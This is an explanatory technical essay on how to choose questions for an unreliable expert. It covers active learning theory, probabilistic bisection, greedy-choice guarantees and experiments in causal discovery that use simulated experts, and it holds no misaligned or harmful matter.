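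Whether to learn from the expert or from one's own trials depends on what the expert's payoff can reveal. If the best action has the same payoff in every possible world, seeing that payoff doesn't reveal which action produced it, and the program correctly relied on its own trials. In a harder test with 500 slightly different possible worlds, choosing the source at each step reduced losses after 2,000 steps by 12 percent compared with always using one source and by 8 percent compared with always using the other. When the best action in the true world had an unmistakable payoff, losses after 500 steps were 99 percent lower than when the program learned alone.

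Jarne Ornia and colleagues then made the expert unreliable, so that it took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. In the worlds with an unmistakable best payoff, a program that treated the expert as always right kept losing heavily. Another program kept a joint probability distribution over the world and how often the expert took each action, much as an analyst can for a line and r. It inferred that the expert was unhelpful and went back to its own trials. An expert who deliberately misleads is more dangerous, because past a certain share of misleading payoffs a trusting program becomes confident in the wrong world, and more data make it more confident.

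### Tired experts

Reliability may also change during the session. A modest decline would matter, since an inspector whose accuracy slips from 90 to 86 percent gives answers that carry 22 percent less information at even odds. Mortágua's (2025) master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a program that chose who should label each item based on their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The people it chose made fewer errors than when it ignored mood and fatigue, though the final model's accuracy improved less. But the people were simulated, and the simulation made tired workers less accurate. The result shows that tracking fatigue helps if fatigue has this effect, but the study didn't measure how quickly real experts tire.

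An analyst can easily check for fatigue by spreading the seed questions over the whole session. If they all come at the start, they measure the expert's reliability only while the expert is fresh, and the analyst will trust the later answers too much.

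## How much choosing questions can save in theory

The value of a single answer depends on the prior and the expert's reliability. Over a whole session, the gain from choosing questions also depends on how the unknowns are connected. It can be very large when every answer bears on all the remaining possibilities, and much smaller when the facts are unrelated.

### One position among 1,024

A seal on a filling line fails at some point during a run of 1,024 jars, and the first bad jar is equally likely to be any of them. An inspector can say whether any given jar is good or bad. If the inspector is always right, the analyst can find the first bad jar in ten questions by asking each time about the middle of the remaining range.

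An analyst picking jars at random will mostly ask about jars outside the range still in doubt. After n random questions, the average share of the run still in doubt is 2/(n + 2), so ten questions leave about 171 candidates on average. The first random question provides 0.72 bits on average, the tenth only 0.13, and all ten together 2.9, compared with ten bits from ten halving questions. To find the exact jar, the analyst has to ask about both the last good jar and the first bad one, which takes about 680 random questions on average, even without repeats.

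Machine-learning researchers call the two approaches active and passive learning, and this is their standard example of what active learning can do. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general result: the number of examples needed to find a threshold to within an error ε is proportional to 1/ε if they are random, but only to log(1/ε) if they are chosen. Doubling the run to 2,048 jars adds one question to the halving search and doubles the number needed with random querying.

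### Halving when some answers are wrong

With r = 0.9, an ordinary halving search finds the right jar only 35 percent of the time, because one wrong answer permanently rules that jar out. Each answer gives at most 0.531 bits of information, so removing all ten bits of uncertainty takes at least 19 questions. With r = 0.7, it takes at least 85 questions.

Probabilistic bisection removes uncertainty at this maximum rate. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, describe the steps:

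1. Ask about the median of the current posterior, the point with half the probability on each side.
2. Multiply the probability of every position on the side the answer favours by 2r, and of every position on the other side by 2(1 − r).
3. Go back to the first step.

Suppose the first bad jar is number 300, but the inspector wrongly calls jar 512 good. There is now a 90 percent probability that the first bad jar is above 512, and the new median is jar 740, whereas ordinary halving would go to 768. The inspector then correctly calls jars 740, 613 and 543 bad, in that order. These three answers raise the probability that the first bad jar is among the first 512 to 58 percent, so the next question is about jar 439, back in the correct half.

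A question at the median always has even odds, so every answer provides the full 1 − h(r) bits, whatever came before. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) shows more generally that if the analyst can always construct an ideal question and the noise stays the same, each answer removes the same expected amount of entropy, so greedy choice is also the best plan for the whole session. With several experts, the amounts add up, so two inspectors with r = 0.9 and r = 0.7 can together provide 0.650 bits per round. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) proves that, with the best questions, questioning experts one after another removes no more entropy than questioning them all at once.

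*Asynchronous Decentralized 20 Questions for Adaptive Search* (2015) traces the method to communications engineering, where Horstein proposed it for sending messages over a noisy line when the sender can see what arrived. Later work proved that the method reaches the line's capacity, the highest rate at which messages can be sent reliably over it.

Nineteen questions is a lower limit, and a guarantee takes more. Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, write that probabilistic bisection seems to work extremely well but is hard to analyse. They use a variant by Burnashev and Zigangirov that restricts the questions to a grid and deliberately treats the answers as less reliable than they are. For an inspector with r = 0.9, the best bound comes from updating as if r were 0.75. The average error after n questions, as a share of the run, is then at most 2 × 0.8^(n/2).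 By this bound, 69 questions are enough to bring the average error below one jar. The error still shrinks exponentially, whereas with random questions it shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

In *The entropy of lies*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) studied a different kind of error, in which the expert may answer falsely up to k times, at any point. For 1,024 equally likely positions, their result is roughly 10 + 3.3k questions, so each permitted lie adds about three questions. Using only questions of the form "Is it at or below c?" is enough to get close to this number.

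### Twenty separate facts

The food-safety analyst may instead have twenty unrelated suppliers. Five have a 50 percent chance of contamination, the other fifteen have a 5 percent chance, and the inspector can answer five questions. The best plan is to ask about the five with a 50 percent chance, since five suppliers picked at random would include only 1.25 of these on average.

| Reliability r | Five chosen questions, in bits | Five random questions | Difference | Ratio |
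|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.000 | 2.324 | 2.676 | 2.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.655 | 1.096 | 1.559 | 2.42 |
| 0.8 | 1.390 | 0.558 | 0.832 | 2.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.594 | 0.235 | 0.359 | 2.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.057 | 0.088 | 2.54 |

As reliability falls, the gain in bits shrinks to almost nothing, but the ratio barely changes, because an unreliable expert makes all the answers less informative in nearly the same proportion. At any reliability in the table, the analyst would need 11 to 13 random questions to match five chosen ones. Choosing therefore saves about as many questions with a poor expert as with a good one, although each question saved would have provided less information.

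Choosing questions has a similar advantage when measured by the number of mistakes. If the analyst makes a best guess about each of the twenty suppliers without asking any questions, 3.25 guesses will be wrong on average. With r = 0.9, five chosen questions reduce this to 1.25 and five random ones to 2.75. With r = 0.7, the figures are 2.25 and 3. In both cases choosing prevents four times as many mistakes as random querying, because at these reliabilities an answer about a supplier at 5 percent never changes the analyst's best guess.

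If the facts are independent, asking the best five of twenty questions can provide at most four times as much information as asking five at random, because five random questions provide on average a quarter of the information that all twenty would. The ratio reaches four only if the other fifteen facts are already certain.

If all twenty suppliers have the same prior, and the inspector is equally reliable about each, every question has the same score. An answer about one supplier doesn't affect the others, so the questions not yet asked still have equal scores. Random choice is then as good as any other, provided the analyst doesn't repeat questions.

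The same can happen when the facts are connected. If exactly one of 1,000 lines is contaminated, nothing hints at which, and the analyst can only ask about one line at a time, finding it takes about 500 questions on average, whatever the order. If the analyst could ask whether the contaminated line is in a given group, halving the candidates each time would find it in about ten questions. The kinds of question the analyst can ask therefore matter as much here as the rule for choosing among them. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) makes this precise with the star number, which is large when a problem contains many possibilities that can only be checked one at a time. Choosing provably helps if the star number is below a certain limit, and when the expert makes errors at a constant rate, that limit shrinks in proportion to 2r − 1.

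### How close greedy choice comes to the best plan

Most real problems lie between the jars and the unrelated suppliers, and nobody can calculate the best plan for them. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, found a condition under which greedy choice is provably not far behind. Let Δ(q | ψ) be the expected benefit of asking question q after the answers ψ. The benefit is adaptive monotone if Δ is never negative, and adaptive submodular if

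$$\Delta(q \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(q \mid \psi')$$

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more. In other words, further answers never make a question more valuable, whatever those answers are.

If both conditions hold, k greedy questions achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the benefit of the best adaptive plan with k questions. Twice as many greedy questions achieve at least 86 percent of it. The guarantee weakens gradually if the scores are inaccurate. If each question chosen has at least half the benefit of the best one available, k questions still achieve at least 39 percent. The 39 percent guarantee also holds under some errors in the prior, for example when the analyst's probability for every possible state is between 0.8 and 1.6 times the correct one.

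The theorem compares greedy choice with the best plan, so it doesn't guarantee any gain over random questions. When the facts are independent and equally uncertain, random choice does as well as the best plan. The theorem also assumes that every question stays available. Loxley (2026), in *Finding optimal measurement sequences for broken or constrained measuring devices*, considers an instrument that searches for a position but breaks the first time the answer is "left". With two measurements, starting in the middle gives 1.5 bits, while starting a third of the way along gives 1.58, because the instrument is then less likely to break. With ten measurements, greedy choice gives just under 2 bits and the best plan gives 3.46, so greedy choice achieves less than 63 percent of the best plan.

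Golovin and Krause apply their condition to generalised binary search, which asks the question expected to rule out the most probability. To identify one of n equally likely hypotheses, this method needs at most (ln(n − 1) + 1)² times as many questions on average as the best plan. An earlier version of the paper gave the factor without the square, but Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017. Older proofs specific to this problem give a single logarithm. For 1,024 hypotheses the squared factor is 63, although the method is exactly optimal in the jar example.

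### Why wrong answers break the guarantee

Generalised binary search counts the hypotheses that an answer rules out, but answers from an expert who can be wrong never rule any out. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that with noisy tests the chance of error stays above zero even after every available test has been run.

Expected information gain still works as a score, but it isn't adaptive submodular, because an answer can make another question more valuable. Suppose two equally reliable inspectors (r = 0.8) can independently judge supplier 7, which has a 30 percent chance of contamination. Before anyone answers, the second inspector's opinion is worth 0.236 bits. If the first inspector says the supplier is contaminated, the probability moves closer to 50 percent and the second opinion becomes worth 0.260 bits.

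Averaged over both possible answers, the second opinion's value falls to 0.162 bits. Diminishing returns on average are enough for a guarantee about fixed questionnaires. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that a set of questions chosen greedily provides at least 63 percent of the information of the best fixed set of the same size. The proof requires the expert's errors to be independent once the truth is known. Pourhabib proves that returns still diminish on average when reliability varies between questions. If the analyst may ask only one question per topic, the guarantee drops to 50 percent.

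Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, recovered a guarantee for adaptive sessions by defining each hypothesis to include both what is true and which answers will be wrong, so that it predicts every answer with certainty. Greedy choice can then fail in two new ways, because the analyst only wants to know what is true.

A greedy analyst can spend questions on details that don't matter. Suppose there are 1,024 possible causes and the analyst only needs to know whether one particular cause is responsible. One question is enough, but an analyst using generalised binary search may ask about 512 other causes first, because the method gives the questions about all the causes the same score.

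Scoring questions only by how much their answers reveal about the conclusion can be just as bad. Suppose a ledger gives the number of a contaminated lot in ten binary digits, but there is a 50% chance that someone has inverted every digit. A clerk can reveal any digit in the ledger, say whether the digits are inverted, or say whether a particular lot is the contaminated one. Eleven questions are enough, one about the inversion and ten about the digits. But as with the coloured tags, these answers are useful only together, so each of the eleven questions scores zero and greedy choice checks the lots one at a time. For 1,024 lots this takes about 512 questions on average.

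Golovin and colleagues' remedy, EC², weights each pair of detailed hypotheses that lead to different conclusions by the product of their probabilities. It then chooses the question expected to eliminate the most weight. Because this objective is adaptive submodular, they could bound the number of questions at 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, where p is the probability of the least likely detailed hypothesis. However, the proof used the theorem that Golovin and Krause later corrected, and the corrected version squares the factor. The bound is loose even without the squaring. With twenty answers at r = 0.9, the least likely pattern of errors alone makes the factor more than 90.

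These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Uncertainty sampling, generalised binary search and the value of information all did worse than random questions when Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between lotteries, though expected information gain did better.

### Errors close to the boundary

Probabilistic bisection assumes that the inspector is equally reliable about every jar. If the seal wears out gradually, jars filled just before and just after it fails will look almost the same. The search then concentrates on the jars that the inspector finds hardest to judge.

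Castro and Nowak describe this with a number κ. Near the boundary, the inspector's margin over a coin toss, r − ½, grows with distance from the boundary raised to the power κ − 1. At κ = 1 there is no decline. At κ = 2 the margin is proportional to the distance, which they consider the most relevant case in practice. Larger values mean a wider zone in which the inspector is nearly guessing. They measure the excess error, which is how much more often the analyst misclassifies an item than someone who knows the true boundary. For κ above 1, the fastest rates at which it can shrink, apart from logarithmic factors, are

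$$\text{chosen: } n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-2)} \qquad\qquad \text{random: } n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-1)}$$

The table shows how many more questions it takes to reduce the excess error to a tenth.

| κ | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a fixed number more (about 21 at r = 0.9) | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 3 | 22 times | 46 times |
| 5 | 40 times | 63 times |
| Very large | 100 times | 100 times |

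An answer with a small margin gives information proportional to the square of that margin. When κ = 2, halving the distance to the boundary halves the margin, so each answer gives a quarter as much information and the next halving takes four times as many questions. The distance therefore shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. The excess error is proportional to the square of the distance, because misjudging items that are nearly a toss-up adds little excess error, so it shrinks as 1/n.

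Frazier and colleagues adapted probabilistic bisection to this situation. Their program repeats the question at the median until one answer is far enough ahead, then updates as if it had received a single reliable answer. A version that allows at most a 5 percent chance of moving in the wrong direction needs at least ten answers at each point, and many more near the boundary. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of points, but only in proportion to about one over the square root of the total number of answers. The method also needs repeated answers to be independent, so it doesn't suit an expert with persistent errors.

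The advantage also shrinks when the boundary depends on several characteristics. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak measure the boundary's complexity with a number ρ, which is zero for a single threshold. When κ = 2 and ρ = 0, the rates are n⁻¹ for chosen questions and n^(−2/3) for random ones. Raising ρ to 4 changes these rates to n^(−1/3) and n^(−2/7). *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) finds that choosing questions can help under one assumption about noise but give no advantage under another that looks similar. It also finds that choosing can save questions for a reason unrelated to noise, because the analyst can spread them evenly along a boundary that random questions might miss.

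### Errors that could be anywhere

Agnostic active learning requires no assumptions about where the expert errs. The analyst chooses a family of rules, such as "contaminated if stored above a certain temperature", and accepts that even the best rule in the family will disagree with a share η of the expert's answers. The aim is to find a rule whose error rate is at most η + ε.

For small ε, the number of random questions needed grows as η/ε². *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that, for every family of rules, choosing questions multiplies this leading term by a factor proportional to η. Earlier general results had an extra factor that limited the improvement to special cases. Up to a constant, chosen questions need about a tenth as many answers when η is 10 percent and two fifths as many when η is 40 percent. A less reliable expert therefore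 reduces the relative advantage of choosing here, unlike in the example of the twenty suppliers.

The saving is much smaller than in the noise-free search for a jar. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) points out that in the agnostic results of its time, the long-run improvement at any fixed noise rate above zero is at best a constant factor. Halving ε quadruples the number of questions, whether they are chosen or random. Exponential savings are possible only while ε is large compared with η. The first agnostic algorithm, proposed by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford in 2006, achieves them for a single threshold as long as ε is more than 16 times η. This is impossible when η is 10 percent, because ε would have to exceed 160 percent.

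These limits are pessimistic because they allow for the worst possible arrangement of errors. If an inspector is wrong on a random 10 percent of looks, a search for the first bad jar takes longer but can still find it. But if the inspector always mistakes the first 102 bad jars for good ones, the search will settle on a jar 102 places too late, and asking the same inspector more questions, whether chosen or random, won't correct the error.

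## Tests with simulated experts

Theory gives the size of the gain only for simple cases, so researchers also measure it by experiment. In many of these experiments, the expert answers questions about a causal graph, which has a node for each variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no loops. Data alone often can't determine the graph, because two variables that rise and fall together may fit an arrow in either direction equally well. Researchers usually measure error by the structural Hamming distance, or number of wrong edges, which is how many arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to reach the true graph. A useful baseline is a graph with no arrows, which has as many wrong edges as the true graph has arrows.

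Nearly all of these experiments use simulated experts. Since the researchers know the true graph, they can count the wrong edges after every question and repeat the session many times.

### Questions the data cannot answer

*Causal discovery using dynamically requested knowledge* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2023) describes two early methods. Cano and colleagues used a form of uncertainty sampling, asking about arrows whose probability was close to one half, and removed about a quarter of the errors with 10 to 20 questions. Masegosa and Moral chose questions by information gain, and about six answers removed about three wrong edges on networks of 23 to 56 variables with 1,000 rows of data.

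Kitson and Constantinou's program, Tabu-AL, builds a graph one change at a time and asks the expert to check any change that looks questionable. They compared four rules for what counts as questionable on 16 networks. The simulated expert was always right and could be asked at most half as many questions as the network had variables. The table gives the average improvement in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. Three of the rules have an adjustable threshold, and their results are shown at the best setting for each.

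| The program asks when | Improvement in F1 |
|---|---|
| Both directions of a new arrow fit the data equally well | 0.207 |
| The two halves of the data give different scores | 0.162 |
| Many combinations of values have fewer than five cases | 0.146 |
| The change makes little difference to the fit | 0.102 |

The last rule helped least. It is the closest to uncertainty sampling because it picks changes on the border between acceptance and rejection. The best rule selects questions that might remain open even with more data of the same kind. About 95 percent of them concerned only the direction of an arrow that the program had already found. Kitson and Constantinou did not test random questions, but asking the expert during the search generally worked better than giving the program randomly selected facts at the start.

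### An expert who gives probabilities

Björkman, Loría and colleagues compared EIG with random querying directly in *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery*. Their program asks how probable it is that one variable directly causes another, and the expert answers with a number ψ between 0 and 1. The program's posterior consists of 60 candidate graphs, each of which assigns a probability g to every possible arrow. To predict the expert's answer, it uses the response model

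$$\psi \sim \text{Beta}\big(10g + 1,\; 10(1-g) + 1\big)$$

This distribution runs from 0 to 1 and peaks at g. If a candidate has g = 0.5, the predicted answers typically fall within about 0.14 of 0.5. If a candidate has g = 1, meaning the arrow is certain, the predicted chance of an answer below 0.5 is 0.5¹¹, or about one in 2,000, so the response model describes an expert who is almost never badly wrong.

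The best question is about an arrow on which the candidates strongly disagree. Because ψ can be any number, the program estimates each EIG by nested Monte Carlo, using all the candidates. It asks several of the highest-scoring questions together, then updates and scores again. Because it scores each question separately, a batch may contain questions whose answers overlap.

To update the candidates, the program converts each answer into imaginary observations. It supposes that the expert began with a Beta(10, 10) belief, centred on one half, and then saw n trials that all confirmed the arrow or all refuted it. For an answer above one half,

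$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{18\psi - 9}{1 - \psi} \right\rfloor$$

An answer of 0.6 counts as 4 observations, 0.75 as 18, 0.9 as 72 and 0.99 as 882. The program multiplies each candidate's prior by gⁿ, where n is the number of observations, or by (1 − g)ⁿ if the answer was below one half. An answer of 0.9 therefore multiplies the odds of a candidate with g = 0.9 against one with g = 0.8 by about 4,800. To reduce this effect, the program applies each answer to only some of the candidates, chosen at random. An answer of 0.9 affects nine in ten on average. An answer of exactly 0 or 1 rules out every graph that contradicts it.

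The program therefore uses one model of the expert to score questions and another to learn from the answers, so the EIG it calculates only approximates the information it will gain. Neither model includes the expert's reliability.

### What r = 0.9 means in this test

Björkman and colleagues' simulated expert draws each answer from a beta distribution whose mean is r if the arrow exists and 1 − r if it doesn't. The variance is 0.05, and r is 0.9 by default. For an arrow that exists, this gives Beta(0.72, 0.08). About 80 percent of answers are within 0.1 of the truth (1 if the arrow exists, 0 if it doesn't), and two thirds are within 0.01.

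About 8 percent of answers fall on the wrong side of one half, but only 2 percent are confidently wrong, meaning below 0.1 for an arrow that exists or above 0.9 for one that doesn't.

The two distributions also show how an analyst who knew them should read an answer. Dividing one by the other, the answer ψ multiplies the odds that the arrow exists by

$$\left(\frac{\psi}{1-\psi}\right)^{0.64}$$

An answer of 0.9 multiplies the odds that an arrow exists by about 4, and an answer of 0.99 multiplies them by about 19. The simulated expert is therefore overconfident. When an arrow has even odds and the expert says 0.99, the arrow exists only 95 percent of the time. Even so, an answer about an even-odds arrow provides about 0.74 bits on average, compared with 0.531 bits for a yes or no from an expert with r = 0.9. An expert giving yes or no answers would have to be right more than 95 percent of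 the time to provide as much information.

Lowering r in this test also makes the expert more hesitant, because the variance stays the same. At r = 0.7, about 20 percent of answers are on the wrong side of one half, not 30 percent. At r = 0.5, the answers cluster around one half, so the expert is useless but seldom gives a strong opinion. This makes the test easier than one with a yes/no expert and the same r.

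### Chosen against random questions

Björkman and colleagues generated networks with an average of two arrows per variable. The effects were either linear or produced by small neural networks, and the arrows were either scattered evenly (Erdős–Rényi graphs) or concentrated on a few hubs (scale-free graphs). In all four combinations, choosing questions by EIG left fewer wrong edges than random querying, both when the number of questions varied and when r varied. More reliable experts improved the graphs more. Björkman and colleagues plotted these comparisons without listing the numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly, but they call it marked for the graphs with hubs.

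They do list numbers for random querying in the non-linear networks with 20 variables, averaged over ten runs.

| Random questions asked | Wrong edges, evenly scattered arrows | Wrong edges, hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 34 |
| 20 | 47 | 32 |
| 40 | 45 | 30 |
| 60 | 44 | 29 |
| 80 | 41 | 27 |
| 100 | 38 | 25 |

A hundred random questions removed only 13 wrong edges in one case and 9 in the other. With 20 variables there are 380 possible arrows, of which about 40 exist, so about nine in ten random questions ask about an arrow that doesn't exist. If most candidates already leave that arrow out, the answer changes little, much like testing a supplier with a 2 percent chance of contamination. There is therefore plenty of room to choose better questions.

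Björkman and colleagues gave an existing method, NTS-NOTEARS, the same kind of answers, rounded to yes or no. It had more wrong edges than their own method at every number of questions, which they attribute to the information lost in rounding. But NTS-NOTEARS started with more wrong edges, and in the networks with hubs it improved more, from 83 wrong edges to 55. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of rounding from the other differences between the methods.

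The tests also varied how many imaginary observations each answer was worth, which made little difference when the expert was highly reliable. At r = 0.5, giving the answers more weight made the graphs worse, because each answer was as likely to be wrong as right.

The full method is designed for data that mix several groups, each with its own causal graph. In one test, it classified 569 breast-cancer records more accurately with the simulated expert's help than without it. No causal graph was known for these records, so the expert answered from graphs that an earlier method had learned from half of them. Björkman and colleagues did not compare chosen with random questions on these data.

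### Three possible answers about each pair

Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, ask about a pair of variables, and the expert gives one of three answers: the first directly causes the second, the second directly causes the first, or neither. Their program, CaPE, needs only a set of candidate graphs, which can come from any method of learning graphs from data. Each candidate gives its arrows a strength w. Apart from a small constant that keeps a logarithm finite, the response model gives the probability that the expert will report an arrow as

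$$P(\text{arrow}) = \frac{u^{\beta}}{1 + u^{\beta}}, \qquad u = \frac{w}{\gamma}$$

where γ is the strength at which the expert is equally likely to notice the arrow or miss it, and β measures how sharply the expert distinguishes strong arrows from weak ones. A second formula of the same kind, with its own β, gives the probability that an expert who reports an arrow also gets its direction right. Bonilla and colleagues set both βs to 10 and, in their synthetic test, γ to 0.1. This expert reports an arrow of strength 0.12 about 86 percent of the time and misses one of strength 0.5 about once in ten million times.

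The program updates its candidates, which they call particles, as follows.

1. Start with equal weights on all the candidates.
2. After each answer, update the weights by Bayes' rule, using the response model.
3. Calculate the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If two of 500 candidates share all the weight equally, it is two.
4. If the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as half the number of candidates, draw a new set in proportion to the weights. The new set contains many copies of the best candidates.
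5. Try small random changes to the copies, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow. Reject any change that creates a loop, and accept the others with a probability that keeps the set representative of the posterior.

Calculating the EIG is cheap because there are only three possible answers, so the program can use the exact sum over answers given earlier.

Bonilla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next question:

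- **EIG** recalculates every score after each answer and asks the best question.
- **Uncertainty sampling** asks about the arrow with the largest p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it exists.
- **The fixed list** ranks the questions by EIG once, before the session, and works down the ranking.
- **Random** picks a question by chance.

For every rule except the fixed list, the program first keeps only the pairs with the largest p(1 − p). The random rule draws from this shortlist, which may already exclude pairs on which the candidates agree. When the shortlist leaves out many pairs, the comparison probably understates the advantage of EIG over ordinary random querying.

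EIG and uncertainty sampling differ here mostly because EIG accounts for all three possible answers, whereas uncertainty sampling scores one arrow at a time. This is unrelated to the expert's errors, which the response model treats as very rare for all but weak arrows. If the candidates are equally divided between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "neither", the answer provides about 1.58 bits and p(1 − p) is 0.22. If they are equally divided between only "A causes B" and "neither", the answer provides one bit but p(1 − p) is 0.25, so uncertainty sampling selects the less informative question.

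The closest alternative to CaPE is AGFN, which Bazaluk, de Souza da Silva and colleagues (2023) describe in *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs*. AGFN allows for hidden common causes, so the expert has a fourth possible answer, that two variables are related only because something unmeasured affects both. With six variables, this raises the number of possible graphs from 3.8 million to about 130 million. Bazaluk and colleagues also choose questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty, and report high accuracy after fewer than four answers. Bonilla and colleagues could not test CaPE against AGFN because AGFN's code was unavailable.

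### Twenty variables and eleven proteins

In the first test, Bonilla and colleagues generated a true graph with 20 variables and made 10,000 candidate graphs by randomly corrupting it. They reversed arrows with probability 0.10, added or removed them with probability 0.05, and altered their strengths. The main text gives the chance of an arrow between each pair of variables as 50 percent, but the appendix gives it as 25 percent, so the graphs had either 95 or 47.5 arrows on average. Over ten runs of 190 questions, EIG did best on all three main measures: the remaining uncertainty, the number of wrong edges, and the probability assigned to the correct answers.

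The true arrows had strengths between 0.5 and 1.5, so this expert made practically no errors. The corruptions were also mostly independent, so an answer about one pair revealed little about the others. The test therefore resembles the earlier example of twenty unrelated suppliers, where choosing questions helps by avoiding those with nearly certain answers.

The second test used measurements of 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells, a standard dataset published by Sachs and colleagues in 2005. Bonilla and colleagues built 500 candidates from 853 observations, and the simulated expert answered from the published network, which has 17 arrows. The shortlist had room for 200 pairs, but 11 proteins form only 110 ordered pairs, so the random rule could choose any of them. The table gives the average number of wrong edges over ten runs.

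| Questions asked | EIG | Uncertainty sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| 40 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 17.3 |

Asking 40 questions chosen by EIG reduced the number of wrong edges by about 14, compared with 11.5 for 40 random questions. The selection method made no real difference for the first ten questions. The gap was clearest at 20 questions, when it was 3.8 edges, about five times its standard error. By 40 questions it had narrowed to 2.2 edges, too small to distinguish reliably from chance with ten runs. Twenty questions chosen by EIG removed almost as many wrong edges as 40 random ones.

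The gap probably narrowed because few unasked questions remained. Eleven proteins form only 55 pairs, so 40 questions could cover nearly three quarters of them, and random querying eventually reaches most of the useful ones. Choosing questions can help most when the budget covers only a small part of the list, but in this test it had no measurable benefit at the smallest budgets.

The final graphs were still poor. A graph with no arrows would have 17 wrong edges, about the same as the average after 40 random questions and only two more than after 40 chosen ones. The expert should have answered almost every question correctly, so the errors probably came from the 500 candidates. They can't include every combination of arrows, and small random changes improve them slowly. When Bonilla and colleagues started from better candidates, generated by a neural network trained on the same data, the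 final graphs had fewer wrong edges and EIG still did best.

### Fifty genes

The third test is closer to a scientific application. It uses measurements of gene activity in a human leukaemia cell line, some taken after researchers had disrupted a single gene. Bonilla and colleagues selected the 50 genes whose activity varied most and built 1,000 candidate graphs from the undisturbed cells. The simulated expert said that gene A causes gene B if the experiments showed that disrupting A clearly changed the activity of B. This was the case for 127 of the 2,450 ordered pairs of genes.

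The program asked 200 questions. Bonilla and colleagues then ranked all possible arrows by probability, counted how many of the top 127 matched an effect in the experiments, and computed a related score for the whole ranking. Results got slightly worse during the first few questions under every rule. Bonilla and colleagues attribute this to early answers that affect only small parts of the graph and temporarily disturb the overall ranking.

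At small budgets, the fixed list did about as well as EIG, as expected, because both rules start with the same scores and a few answers seldom change the ranking much. An analyst with a short session could therefore get most of the benefit by preparing the list beforehand, and the expert wouldn't have to wait for calculations. But the fixed list soon stopped improving, and from about 100 questions EIG was clearly the best of the four.

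Uncertainty sampling became worse as it asked more questions, possibly because it counts every arrow in a candidate graph, however weak, while the response model treats very weak arrows as absent. If half the candidates contain such an arrow, p(1 − p) is at its maximum, but an answer of "neither" fits all the candidates equally well. That answer changes nothing, so the program may ask about the same pair again.

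The random rule had an advantage in this test because the shortlist contained only 800 of the 2,450 pairs. The expert also answered a slightly different question from the one the program asked. Disrupting gene A can change gene B through a third gene, so some of the expert's arrows represented indirect effects, while the candidates represented only direct ones. If two genes affected each other, the expert answered "neither" because none of the three answers fit. Despite these mismatches, EIG did best at the larger budgets.

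### When the expert does not fit the response model

Bonilla and colleagues repeated the test with 20 variables using five other simulated experts, but kept the program's assumed value of β at 10. The right-hand column of the table follows from their formulas if the small constant is negligible.

| Change to the expert | Errors about arrows that exist |
|---|---|
| β drawn at random between 2 and 18 for each pair | Misses at most 4 percent |
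| Reverses the direction in 15 percent of the arrows reported | 15 percent in the wrong direction |
| Says "neither" in place of 20 percent of the arrows reported | Misses 20 percent |
| β = 1, called "very noisy" | Misses about 10 percent |
| β = 0.5, called "extremely noisy" | Misses about 25 percent |

Expected information gain (EIG) did about as well as the other rules or better in every case, though learning was slower under every rule with the noisiest expert. Even this "very noisy" expert, who finds nine in ten arrows and rarely reports one that doesn't exist, would be very good by the standards of most fields. The first change has little effect, but the other three are more demanding.

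The program coped with an error rate of 15 or 20 percent even though it treated such errors as almost impossible. In a causal graph, each answer is mainly about one pair of variables, so a wrong answer leaves a wrong edge there but does limited damage elsewhere. In the search for the first bad jar, by contrast, a single wrong answer could permanently rule out the correct position.

Ankan and Textor (2025), in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, combine statistical tests with expert advice to revise a graph step by step. Bonilla and colleagues report that in Ankan and Textor's simulations, this worked better than using data alone if the expert got the direction of an arrow right at least two times in three. This threshold is for using the expert at all, and doesn't measure how much choosing the questions adds.

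### How far a simulated expert resembles a person

Results from simulated experts apply to people only if people make similar errors, and the usual simulations simplify those errors in several ways.

First, the simulated expert's errors are normally independent. In *From Guess2Graph* (2025), the expert classifies each possible edge correctly with a fixed probability, regardless of its other answers. *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* (2023) also uses a single error rate for the expert's mistakes about direction, although it accounts for dependence among the true directions. But a person with a mistaken theory of a pathway would get many related pairs consistently wrong. Those answers would support each other, and the program would assign a high probability to the wrong graph.

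None of these experts tries to mislead, either. Bonilla and colleagues prove that CaPE will eventually find the true graph, as far as the data and answers can distinguish it from others, if the correct answer is always the most likely one and the program keeps asking about every doubtful pair. With three possible answers, an expert who is right only 40 percent of the time could meet the first condition. But the proof assumes a fresh judgement each time, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the expert repeats the same errors when asked again.

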